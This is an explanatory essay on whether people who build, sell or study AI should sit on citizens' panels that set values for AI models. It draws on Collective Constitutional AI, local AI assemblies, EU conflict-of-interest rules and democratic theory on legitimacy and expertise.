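# Should domain insiders be excluded from panels that set values for AI systems?

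## What value-setting panels are and how their answers reach an AI model

A value-setting panel is a group of people whom an AI developer or a public body asks which principles or preferences an AI system should follow. Some panels meet in person over several weekends and write recommendations. In others, members get a link from a survey company and vote from home on rules for a chatbot. Their answers matter because a chatbot's manners and values come from training, and somebody has to decide what to train it towards. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, staff have mostly made that decision.

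The organisers of a panel have to decide who sits on it. The hard case is the *domain insider*, a person whose work gives them technical knowledge of AI, a stake in it, or both. For example, an engineer at an AI company will understand the questions better than most panel members, but may also earn a living from the systems that the panel wants to govern.

### How ratings and written rules change a model

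A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a cruel passage as readily as a kind one. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further towards the behaviour they want. They specify that behaviour through human ratings, written principles, or both.

The method that relies on ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer pays people, usually called annotators, to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns from many such picks to give every response a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. As Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, point out, many RLHF systems build on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and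 $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Nobody in this process writes down a value, so anyone who wants to know what the model learned to prefer has to infer it from thousands of choices.

Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, starts from a *constitution*, a written list of principles for the model. For each prompt in a database, a grader model reads two possible responses and decides which better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The grader's choices then replace the annotators' choices used in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a gain in openness, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but not the choices of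 crowdworkers. A written list also makes a panel practical, because a thousand strangers can vote on its sentences.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a long document with hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and worked examples of good and bad responses. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that staff train models towards the document and test models against it, but that the models do not yet fully match the behaviour it describes. The same caveat applies to constitutions, so a panel can get a sentence into either kind of document and still not get the behaviour it wants. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on one follows any particular principle in it.

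### Mini-publics and sortition

The idea of asking ordinary people comes from democratic theory. *Sortition* is selection by lottery, often adjusted so that the group mirrors the population. *Deliberation* is reasoned debate among the people selected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes how scholars such as the political theorist Hélène Landemore combine the two in *mini-publics*, which are temporary citizens' assemblies.

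Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a civic assembly in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. According to The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, the county would mail invitations to residents, and the organisers would then draw a panel of about 40 from those who replied, balancing it by gender, race, location and other traits. Academics, officials and advocates would brief the members. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents met over three weekends and produced 35 recommendations for the county council to consider. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says there were 40 members, who approved those 35 from more than 50 proposals with strong consensus. Each member spent around 40 hours on the assembly, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines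 for local government*.

Under this design, members arrive knowing little, experts teach them, and the members then decide. If the teaching works, the panel can gain the experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. But the lottery does not keep insiders out. The selection criteria that Mehr Demokratie names are age, gender, background and place of residence, not occupation, so a software engineer who answered the letter could have won a seat like anyone else. Engineers may even be more likely to answer, because people reply to invitations on subjects that interest them. Balancing the panel by age and address does not correct for an interest in AI.

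### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-documented attempt to put a public's values into a working language model dates from 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public-input exercises on AI, asked about a thousand Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, then trained a model on the result. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution Claude was using at the time. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post announcing the results, the company said it wanted the preferences of many people who did not work there. The later paper's seven authors all worked at one of the two organisations, so the evidence on how well the exercise went comes from the people who ran it, though they published their data and were frank about their judgment calls.

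The organisers chose how to recruit members of the public. They considered advertising on social media, asking their own networks, and starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and letting members recruit others. The last method would probably have filled the panel with insiders. They settled on a sample of 1,002 US adults, which the survey company PureSpectrum matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race.

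**Screening.** The organisers also decided whom to screen out, and this step bears most directly on insiders. The appendix to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reproduces two multiple-choice screening questions. One asked what topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other asked what news they had read about in the last four months. Only people who ticked generative AI in both answers were invited. (The main text describes the test more loosely, as having read about the subject *or* discussed it.) The organisers added the screen because people in pilots without it were confused and submitted rambling text that had nothing to do with AI.

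Huang and colleagues screened for people who had both talked and read about generative AI in recent months. They assumed that this would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, since having heard of ChatGPT is a far lower bar than the screen set. The paper lists no question about occupation and no screen for people who work in AI, so a machine-learning engineer would have passed easily, while a bus driver who had never thought about chatbots would have been excluded. Whatever the organisers intended, the screen selected for familiarity with AI and so favoured insiders.

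Participants voted through Polis, an open-source platform where people mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can add their own. An empty list had confused people in the pilots, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's constitution. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because the list eventually grew to 275 statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

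According to the published lists, at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the finished constitution nearly word for word, alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine come from the seven that the researchers took from Anthropic. One is the principle about respecting "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". Anthropic later cited this principle as an example of the public arriving at something similar to the company's own text, but participants only voted for it and did not come up with it.

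**Proposing and voting.** The participants made the decisions at this stage, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Each had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. They did not talk to each other, and no experts briefed them, so the exercise had the representative sample of a mini-public without the deliberation. Huang and colleagues thought discussion might have produced a more reflective public voice.

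The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand, and cut them from 1,127 to 275. Most of the grounds for removal were ones any moderator would use: duplication, nonsense, abuse and incoherence. Others required technical judgment. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, and they removed demands about product features because they did not consider these to be values. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. Anthropic conceded that reasonable people could disagree with the results.

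**Scoring for consensus.** The votes supplied the numbers, and the researchers chose the formula. Polis's software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, and then sorts neighbours into opinion groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. Each statement $s$ then gets a *group-aware consensus* score, which multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agrees:

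$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A statement supported by 98% of the larger group and 64% of the smaller group has the same 86% support overall, but its score is 0.98 × 0.64, or 0.63. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the first statement is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only roughly right, since a statement with a large majority can still be excluded if the dissent is concentrated in one group.

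The formula also limits how much a few insiders can change the result by voting alone. If twenty AI workers were all in the smaller group and voted the same way, they could move its agreement rate by about five percentage points, enough to defeat a borderline statement but little else. They would have far more room to influence a panel whose members talk to one another.

The researchers, not the participants, set the cut-off. To reduce the risk of the training going wrong, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the cut-off. The excluded statements included "AI should be an ordained minister" and a pair of opposites, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare. The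 paper presents that pair as conflicting public statements, but both were on the researchers' seed list.

The researchers decided how to merge and reword the statements. Three of them independently merged overlapping statements, then settled their differences by discussion. This kept any one idea from gaining weight through repetition, but Anthropic admitted that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have been truer to majority opinion. The researchers then reworded every statement to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This slightly changes the meaning of a prohibition. "The AI should never control humans" rules something out, whereas choosing the response *least likely* to control humans only requires comparing the two responses on offer.

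The result was a list of 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares with the company's own 58. The researchers tagged the ideas in both lists and found roughly 50% overlap. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and people with disabilities, and it more often described good conduct than forbade bad conduct. Nearly all of the last fifteen principles on Anthropic's list concern threats to humanity or an AI's own identity and desires, including a desire for power. The public's list has only a few principles of this kind, including one against jealousy towards humans.

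Anthropic's staff trained and tested two small models that differed only in their constitutions, "Public" and "Standard". Both learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, so annotators also influenced the Public model. The first versions were annoying to use, and one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. No participant voted on that weight, though it probably affected how the model came across more than most of the 75 principles did.

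The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for Public and 72.4% for Standard on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, especially on disability, which fits the emphasis in its constitution. Paid raters compared the models in conversation, 500 times for each pair, and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The reported results on harmlessness are too inconsistent to rely on. Huang and colleagues report a gap of 22 points on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, which means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. They call the gap barely significant, label it "harmfulness" in the table and "harmlessness" in the text, and then interpret it as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

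On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of real Americans, the Public model resembled every political group slightly less than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is probably because it declined to give opinions more often. The public had asked for impartiality, which is different from wanting an assistant that shares their politics, so a model that did as they wished would score lower on a test of resemblance.

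So the public's choices probably reached the model partly, through a process in which insiders controlled most of the steps. Participants decided what to propose and how to vote. Staff of the two organisations decided who could take part, what the first voters saw, which proposals to keep, where to set the cut-off, how to word the final text and how much weight to give it in training. Excluding AI workers from the 1,002 participants would not have changed the staff's control over those decisions.

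### Who has asked the public since

Developers still consult the public but make the final decision themselves. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a cross-section of staff approves the final text, with public feedback as one input. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked sample responses, and OpenAI decided internally which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

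Anthropic's largest recent effort in the United States is an opinion survey, not a rule-setting exercise. In late 2025 the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company, including people who never use AI, whom the 2023 screen would mostly have turned away. Their absence could well have mattered in 2023. Anthropic (2026) found that 70% of people who do not use AI worried about job losses from it, against 54% of those who use it at work every day. However, the heaviest users gave almost the same answers as everyone else on how far government should step in. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure for independent experts was 43%, which suggests that the public distrusts the companies more than it distrusts technical knowledge.

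Public bodies have tended to choose panel members by lottery and use specialists as advisers. In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents make up a citizens' assembly on responsible digital technology, a broader subject than AI. Two staff members of FARI, a university institute for AI, advise the residents and help analyse their proposals, while the residents write the recommendations (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

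Some proposals would give panels much more control. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* sketches a council of randomly selected citizens that would choose a small set of model constitutions, and the US government would give contracts only to developers that adopted one of them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That independence concerns who runs the assembly and leaves open who may sit in it, so an independently run lottery could still select an AI company's engineer.

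Membership matters more as panels gain power. When a company treats a panel's answers as advice, a badly composed panel gives bad advice, but the company remains responsible for what it does. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticizes Anthropic's constitution for leaving Anthropic to decide. If a panel had real authority, its members would decide instead, and people outside the panel would want to know whether those members had any right to decide for them. Should such a panel exclude the people who build, sell or study AI? If it admits them, should they have a vote, a minority of the seats, or only a chance to speak and answer questions?

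## Who counts as a domain insider

An engineer at an AI company knows how the systems work, earns money from them, answers to a developer and probably shares the outlook of colleagues. Other people have only some of these properties, so the word "insider" is less clear than it seems from this example. Organisers who want to keep insiders off a panel have to decide which properties they object to.

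### Four properties in one word

*Technical knowledge* is an understanding of how developers train, test and deploy AI systems. Some institutions look for people who have this knowledge without the ties to AI companies that often come with it. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for a scientific panel that helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. Members need a high level of expertise, but under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) they cannot be employees or contractors of an AI provider. Anthropic makes a similar separation in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says the trust has "financially disinterested trustees with expertise" in AI safety and several other subjects.

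A *financial stake* is wealth that rises or falls with the fortunes of AI companies. People can acquire one by buying shares, even if they know nothing about how AI works. *Employment by a developer* can come without either a financial stake or technical knowledge. For example, a cook in an AI company's canteen who earns an hourly wage and has no shares needs no technical knowledge and could do the same job at a bank.

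A *professional outlook* is the set of assumptions and priorities that people pick up from a line of work, such as the assumption that a more capable model is a better one. It can outlast the job. A retired recruiter who spent twenty years working with AI companies may still have the industry's outlook, even if they own no shares and never learned to code.

A domain insider's knowledge of AI or stake in it has to come from their work. A cook at an AI company is therefore barely an insider, although a rule based on who pays people's wages would exclude the cook along with the engineers. "Work" also has to mean building, selling or studying AI. Otherwise, every translator who fears being replaced by a chatbot would count as an insider, and a ban on insiders would exclude a large part of the workforce.

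### Guerrero's interested expert

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, gives a more exact account of why such people are awkward to place. He was writing about courtrooms, but his definition is general. The members of a group are *interested experts* on a set of questions if they meet three conditions:

1. *Epistemic excellence.* They are highly valuable for answering those questions. They may get the answers right more often than other people, see which considerations matter, or have methods for working out answers later.
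2. *Distinctive interests.* They are likely to have preferences, interests or values on the topic that set them apart from the wider political community.
3. *Reasonable divergence.* Morality and rationality do not require everyone else to share those values, or it is at least controversial whether they do.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose AI researchers cared more than most people about stopping chatbots from helping to build weapons. If everyone ought to care that much, the public would be at fault, and the difference would be no reason to distrust the researchers. Insiders may well believe that everyone ought to share many of their views. Guerrero's condition covers values whose status is merely controversial, so organisers can apply it without settling who is right.

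One of his examples is Ginny Morgan, an invented biochemist who works on safety for a company that develops genetically modified crops. Over time she comes to believe that the crops are vital for reducing world hunger, and she starts campaigning for rules that permit them. A researcher at an AI company could be in the same position with language models.

Guerrero separates two kinds of interest. A *narrow interest* is a stake in one's own wealth or health, or that of close friends and family. A *broad interest* is a preference for an outcome because one thinks it better for others, such as a town, a species or everyone who will ever live. Guerrero calls an interest *mixed* when a person wants the same thing for both reasons. He concedes that people deceive themselves about their reasons. An engineer who owns AI stock and believes that faster progress will cure diseases may not know how much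 of that belief depends on the stock.

He also distinguishes three ways of becoming an interested expert:

- Experience can cause both the knowledge and the interest. Guerrero's example is a man who used drugs, spent 12 years in prison and now campaigns for prison reform. In AI, it might be someone who lost a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm and spent a year fighting the decision.
- Interest can cause knowledge, as with an insurance salesperson whose love of bees leads her to study pesticides. Many people who work on AI safety worried about AI before they knew much about it.
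- Knowledge can cause interest, as with a lung doctor who turns against cigarettes after years of treating cancer patients. An engineer who took a job for the salary and came to fear the product, or to admire it, would belong here.

Guerrero nicknames these people Livers, Lovers and Learners. Lovers in particular may have read only one side of the evidence. He answers that people can learn to criticise their own views, and that in fields such as medicine and law, nearly all the people who know most about how to regulate the profession have a stake in it.

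How long an exclusion would have to last depends on the source of the insider's interest. An interest that comes from a salary ends with the job. But people who entered the field because of what they already believed will still believe it after they resign, so a rule that readmits them two years later addresses only their financial interest.

Guerrero would exclude only people with narrow interests from juries, a rule that is harder to apply to a value-setting panel. A jury mostly has to find out what happened, so a juror's unusual values matter mainly as a source of error. Members of a value-setting panel are asked what they value, so an insider's unusual preferences are legitimate answers, and the worry is that they will be too common on the panel or get too much weight. The rule also relies on narrow interests being rare. Few people gain or lose money from a particular trial, but a great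 many could gain or lose work because of AI. Organisers using the rule would need to decide how large a personal stake justifies exclusion.

### Knowing AI and knowing the field where it is used

A panel on medical AI deals with two domains, and a radiologist may be an insider only in medicine. Radiologists know what happens to a patient when someone misses a tumour, but may have no idea how a neural network learns. They may also worry that software will take over the reading of scans.

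The organisers of a 2023 Australian citizens' jury excluded both AI and health care insiders. The jury of 30 had to recommend when, if ever, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The invitation, reproduced in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and Carolan, 2024), went to 6,000 randomly chosen addresses. It ruled out "people who have worked with artificial intelligence" and clinicians directly involved in patient care, though a retired surgeon could apply. "Worked with" could mean building an AI system or merely using one. This ambiguity probably made little difference in early 2023, but by late 2026 a literal reading would exclude many office workers.

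Insiders were harder to define for two UK juries in 2019, with 18 members each. The juries considered whether AI systems used in stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, job recruitment and criminal justice should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The organisers interviewed shortlisted applicants by telephone. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes a single check for both substantial expertise on the topic and any "special or conflicting interest". This treats expertise and a stake in the outcome as the same problem, and it leaves unclear whether a nurse, a recruiter or a police officer had expertise on "the topic".

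The jurors' choices depended on the field. For kidney matching, 33 of the 36 chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation, but only 8 did so for criminal justice. A police officer's experience would probably affect how they voted on the criminal justice question.

A panel for a general-purpose chatbot cannot practically exclude both AI insiders and insiders of the fields where the chatbot is used. People use chatbots for schoolwork, legal questions, medical worries and programming, so almost any working adult is an insider of some field of use. Organisers can reasonably consider excluding a field's practitioners when a panel covers one application. When a panel covers a model's whole constitution, they can practically exclude only AI insiders.

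### Seven hard cases

The EU's scientific panel provides a test for who counts as an insider, because officials had to decide which ties to AI should disqualify experts. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes a form on which applicants declare their interests. They list any relevant jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the past five years. They also list current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, copyrights or patents that the panel's work might affect, and positions in which they defended an opinion on the subject.

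A current job or contract with an AI provider rules an applicant out. Officials judge everything else case by case, and can appoint someone but keep them out of particular discussions or votes. The draft rules were stricter and required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Commission may have concluded that this would leave too few experts to choose from.

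Organisers of a value-setting panel could copy that line and exclude only people who currently work for or contract with a developer (a payroll ban). Or they could exclude everyone who builds, sells or studies AI for a living (an occupation ban).

| Person | Technical knowledge | Financial stake | Employed by a developer | Professional outlook | Payroll ban | Occupation ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
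| Engineer at an AI company, with shares | Yes | Large | Yes | Yes | Excluded | Excluded |
| Academic with a company grant | Yes | Research money | No | Yes | Usually admitted | Excluded |
| Staff member of an AI safety charity | Varies | Salary | No | Yes | Admitted | Depends on the job |
| Former employee turned critic | Yes | Perhaps shares | Not now | Yes, but altered | Admitted | Depends on current work |
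| Paid annotator | A little | Wages | Sometimes | Slight | Depends on the contract | Probably excluded |
| Illustrator whose work a developer used in training | Usually no | Copyright and commissions | No | That of another trade | Admitted | Admitted |
| Member of the public with Anthropic shares | Usually no | Usually small | No | No | Admitted | Admitted |

**The engineer** is clearly an insider, and the money involved explains much of the suspicion. In 2024, OpenAI let eligible employees sell up to $10 million of stock each (Fortune, 2024). By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares (HR Reporter, *AI liquidity*). An engineer may also sincerely hold broad views about AI, but no organiser could separate those views from a narrow financial interest that large.

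**The academic** falls under a payroll ban only if they personally have a contract with a developer. The ban does not apply if the company's agreement is with the university, but it would apply to a personal consulting contract for a fraction of the money. The EU's form partly closes this gap by requiring applicants to declare support to "the research entity to which you belong", but a colleague who received none of the grant then has to declare it too.

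**The charity worker** has a strong outlook on AI but no shares in AI companies. A researcher at the charity is a domain insider because they study AI for a living, but its bookkeeper is not. Both of their salaries depend on donors continuing to worry about AI, so they have a narrow interest as well as a broad one. People who object to industry influence tend to overlook this narrow interest because it may conflict with the companies' interests. A ban based on occupation would exclude some of the industry's best-informed opponents along with its employees.

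**The former employee turned critic** has an engineer's knowledge and may still own shares in the company. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, former employees could each sell at least $2 million of stock. A critic who kept some would lose money if their criticism seriously damaged the company. That is a reason to trust their sincerity, but they still have a financial stake. The EU's form requires applicants to list the old job only if they held it within the past five years.

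**The annotator** directly helps to build AI, since a model learns from the ratings. But the work teaches someone to apply a rating guide, not how training works, and an hourly wage is a modest stake. A payroll ban would cover annotators the developer pays directly but not those paid through another firm, so an organiser could exclude one annotator and admit another who rates the same responses.

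**The illustrator** is not an insider under either ban, yet may have more to lose than anyone else in the table except the engineer. A panel's decision on how a model should respond to requests for pictures in a living artist's style could directly affect the illustrator's income. That is a narrow interest, so Guerrero's jury rule, applied literally, would exclude the illustrator and admit a safety campaigner whose interests were purely broad. The EU's form does cover copyrights. A rule that keeps financial stakes off a panel will exclude people AI has harmed as well as people it has made rich.

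**Shareholders** became a practical problem on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported that about 15% of the offering went to individual investors. These investors are not domain insiders, because their stake does not come from work on AI, and neither ban covers them. How much someone holds matters more than whether they hold any shares. If a panel's decision moved the share price by 1%, someone with €10,000 of shares would gain or lose €100, while an engineer with $5 million of them would gain or lose $50,000. A cut-off like the EU's is a sensible way to catch large holdings without catching small ones.

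### What a screening form can detect

Forms work best for facts that leave a record, such as employers, contracts, grants and patents, which an organiser can check against a CV or a list of publications. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project could probably have identified most of the AI engineers in their 2023 exercise by adding one question about occupation to the two screening questions they used. Checking the answers is feasible for a panel of 40, but expensive for a thousand people who join online through a survey company.

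Share ownership is harder, because many people do not know what they own. Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace pension plans could in time give ordinary Americans a holding in the company. Many savers think they already have one, but FitzGerald (2026) explains in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* that funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, will not own Anthropic before late 2027. If asked about such holdings now, savers who assume their fund has bought in would make false declarations, and after 2027 people might leave out real holdings they had forgotten. Asking only about shares that people bought themselves or received from an employer would avoid most of these errors.

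The EU panel's definition of close family also misses some personal ties. It covers only a spouse or registered partner, children and parents, so it leaves out a brother who works at an AI company or an unregistered partner who owns a lot of its stock. Guerrero would count either as a source of narrow interest. The form ends by asking about anything else that might undermine the applicant's independence, but this reveals such ties only if the applicant chooses to mention them.

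Unless panel organisers test applicants' technical knowledge, they have to rely on what applicants say about it. The UK organisers interviewed applicants by telephone, but they also offered £500 for five days' service, which gave applicants a reason to play down what they knew.

A list of someone's jobs and holdings will not reveal their professional outlook. Organisers can ask for opinions directly, but excluding people for their answers would mean choosing a panel by its views. The UK organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with automated systems making more decisions without human intervention, and used the answers to balance the jury, aiming to match a national survey of 2,074 adults. They came fairly close, with 22% of jurors "not at all comfortable" against 26% in the survey. An AI engineer could still pass such a question by giving an ordinary answer, which might be sincere.

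## The argument from legitimacy

An organiser who bars AI engineers from a panel owes them a reason, and legitimacy is an obvious one to consider. *Normative legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, and *perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a body has that right. A company could fill a panel with its own staff without disclosing it and still win broad acceptance for the result. The panel would have perceived legitimacy but very little normative legitimacy. People who dislike a fair panel's conclusions may also deny that it had the right to decide. Surveys measure only what people believe, so they cannot settle whether a ban on insiders is right. A developer that wants the public to accept its model's rules will still care about the survey results.

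### Who takes part, how they proceed and what results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision that goes against their own preferences. He draws two answers from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. *Input legitimacy* depends on who takes part, and requires decisions to start from what the people concerned actually want. *Output legitimacy* depends on whether the results serve those people's common interest. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) adds *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on the process between input and output. Decision-makers should be efficient, open about what they are doing, accountable for it and willing to consult.

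Engineers are members of the public, so input legitimacy gives no obvious reason to keep them off a panel, and their knowledge may well improve the output. Any trouble they cause is probably in the throughput, meaning the panel's procedure. A biased procedure makes people doubt everything else about the panel, although a good one cannot make up for a panel that represented nobody or wrote bad rules. For example, one member with undisclosed AI shares could discredit months of careful work.

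### The argument in five steps

The case for exclusion runs as follows:

1. Setting an AI system's values exercises power over people who did not choose those values.
2. Such power needs a justification that those people could accept, or else they need an equal share in it.
3. Technical knowledge gives no special authority on questions of value.
4. Insiders on a panel have more than an equal share of influence.
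5. So insiders should not sit on the panel.

### Power over people who did not choose

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Estlund uses "legitimacy" to mean that a state may morally issue and enforce its commands, given the process that produced them. A chatbot's constitution doesn't command anyone. If Claude refuses to write a cruel limerick, the user can write one without help or try another company's model, and nobody is punished. On these definitions, a panel that sets values for a consumer chatbot might not need legitimacy.

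But people often have no say over the AI systems that affect them. Job applicants, for example, do not choose the software that sorts their applications. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury of about 20 Brussels residents that considered a more extreme case, a hypothetical AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout. Residents could not switch to another grid, and whoever set the system's priorities would decide whose homes lost power.

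So premise 1 is true of AI that governments, employers or hospitals impose on people. For a chatbot people choose themselves, it becomes more plausible as the number of serious alternatives shrinks. The premise also assumes the panel has some power. The people OpenAI consulted in 2025 had very little, because OpenAI's staff made the final decisions.

### An acceptable justification or an equal share

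Premise 2 allows either of two standards, and insiders fare differently under each.

For Estlund, a justification must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Mistaken views often qualify, but the views of racists and of people who simply want to dominate others do not. He argues that a government could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the pope had direct access to God's will.

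The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that Estlund's argument seems very close to a circular defence of democracy. He added that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". The circularity worry has some force, because Estlund's book leaves the list of disqualified views open, so whoever fills it in can rig the test.

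Estlund points out that a coin toss treats everyone equally, since nobody has any chance of changing the outcome. Most people would still object to a government that made decisions by tossing coins. He concludes that, besides equal treatment, they want a procedure with some tendency to produce good decisions. His model is the jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make a correct verdict more likely. If value-setting panels work the same way, insiders' knowledge adds to a panel's legitimacy when it improves the panel's decisions.

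Whether or not insiders are excluded, almost everyone has only a chance of being selected for a panel by lottery. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected to strong powers for citizens' forums on this ground. As Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) summarise her objection in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, people outside a forum will never know whether its recommendations match their own interests and values, so giving it authority asks them for "blind deference". Barring engineers does not answer this objection, because after several weekends of briefings the lay members also know far more than their neighbours and may no longer agree with them.

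Limiting a panel to one country excludes even more people. Only Americans took part in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, although people all over the world use Claude. Scharpf describes the same problem between states. The German central bank's interest rate decisions could affect unemployment in France, where no democratic process had approved them. Someone who thinks everyone affected should have an equal share in the decision should probably worry about the exclusion of billions of people abroad before that of a few engineers.

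A ban on insiders fails the equal-share standard because it gives them a smaller share than everyone else. It could still pass the acceptability standard if an engineer could accept the reason for it.

### Knowing better does not make anyone the boss

A surgeon knows more than the patient but still needs the patient's permission to operate. Estlund uses the doctor's case to separate expertise from authority, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He applied the point to economists in a debate with Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006). Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could still doubt it, and he thinks that is enough to make extra votes for economists unjustified.

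Estlund makes this argument while granting that some people have better moral judgement than others. Philosophers disagree about whether there are *moral experts*, people whose views on right and wrong deserve the kind of trust we give to a good doctor's diagnosis. One argument for moral experts is that someone who has spent years thinking about when it is acceptable to lie will have met more hard cases than most of us and will notice inconsistencies more quickly. But we can check an engineer's competence by whether the bridge stays up, and ethics has no equivalent test. Professional ethicists also disagree about the basics, so an outsider who wanted to defer to a moral expert would not know which one to pick.

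If moral experts exist, learning to train a neural network is unlikely to make someone one of them. The debate over whether they exist matters more for AI ethicists, who are also domain insiders and can claim to have thought about the moral questions. But Estlund's reply applies to them too, because other people can reasonably doubt that the ethicists are right.

Technical facts affect what a value judgement means in practice. An engineer among the participants in the 2023 exercise could have explained why the model was unable to report illegal activity, and suggested a version of that rule that made sense. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) sets out a broader case for expert leadership, on the grounds that evidence rather than agreement settles scientific questions and that some decisions about AI need a fast, informed response. That is a good reason to let experts answer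 the factual questions. Pop Stefanija and Heyman reserve citizens' juries for problems that involve trade-offs and value judgements, have no clear right answer and are not purely technical. Most principles in a chatbot's constitution fit that description, though applying them often requires technical knowledge.

Premise 3 therefore seems sound, but it isn't enough to justify exclusion. It means only that insiders have no extra authority on questions of value. The same is true of bus drivers, and nobody suggests keeping them off panels.

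The philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, has tried to turn Estlund's argument around. In an article discussed in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He starts from a defect in some voters, so he does not have to claim that knowledge gives anyone authority over others. The case against insiders has the same structure, except that it would disqualify the informed, and it faces the same difficulty. An engineer can reasonably doubt that working on AI has spoiled her judgement about how a chatbot should treat people, just as an uninformed voter can doubt that Brennan's test measures anything important.

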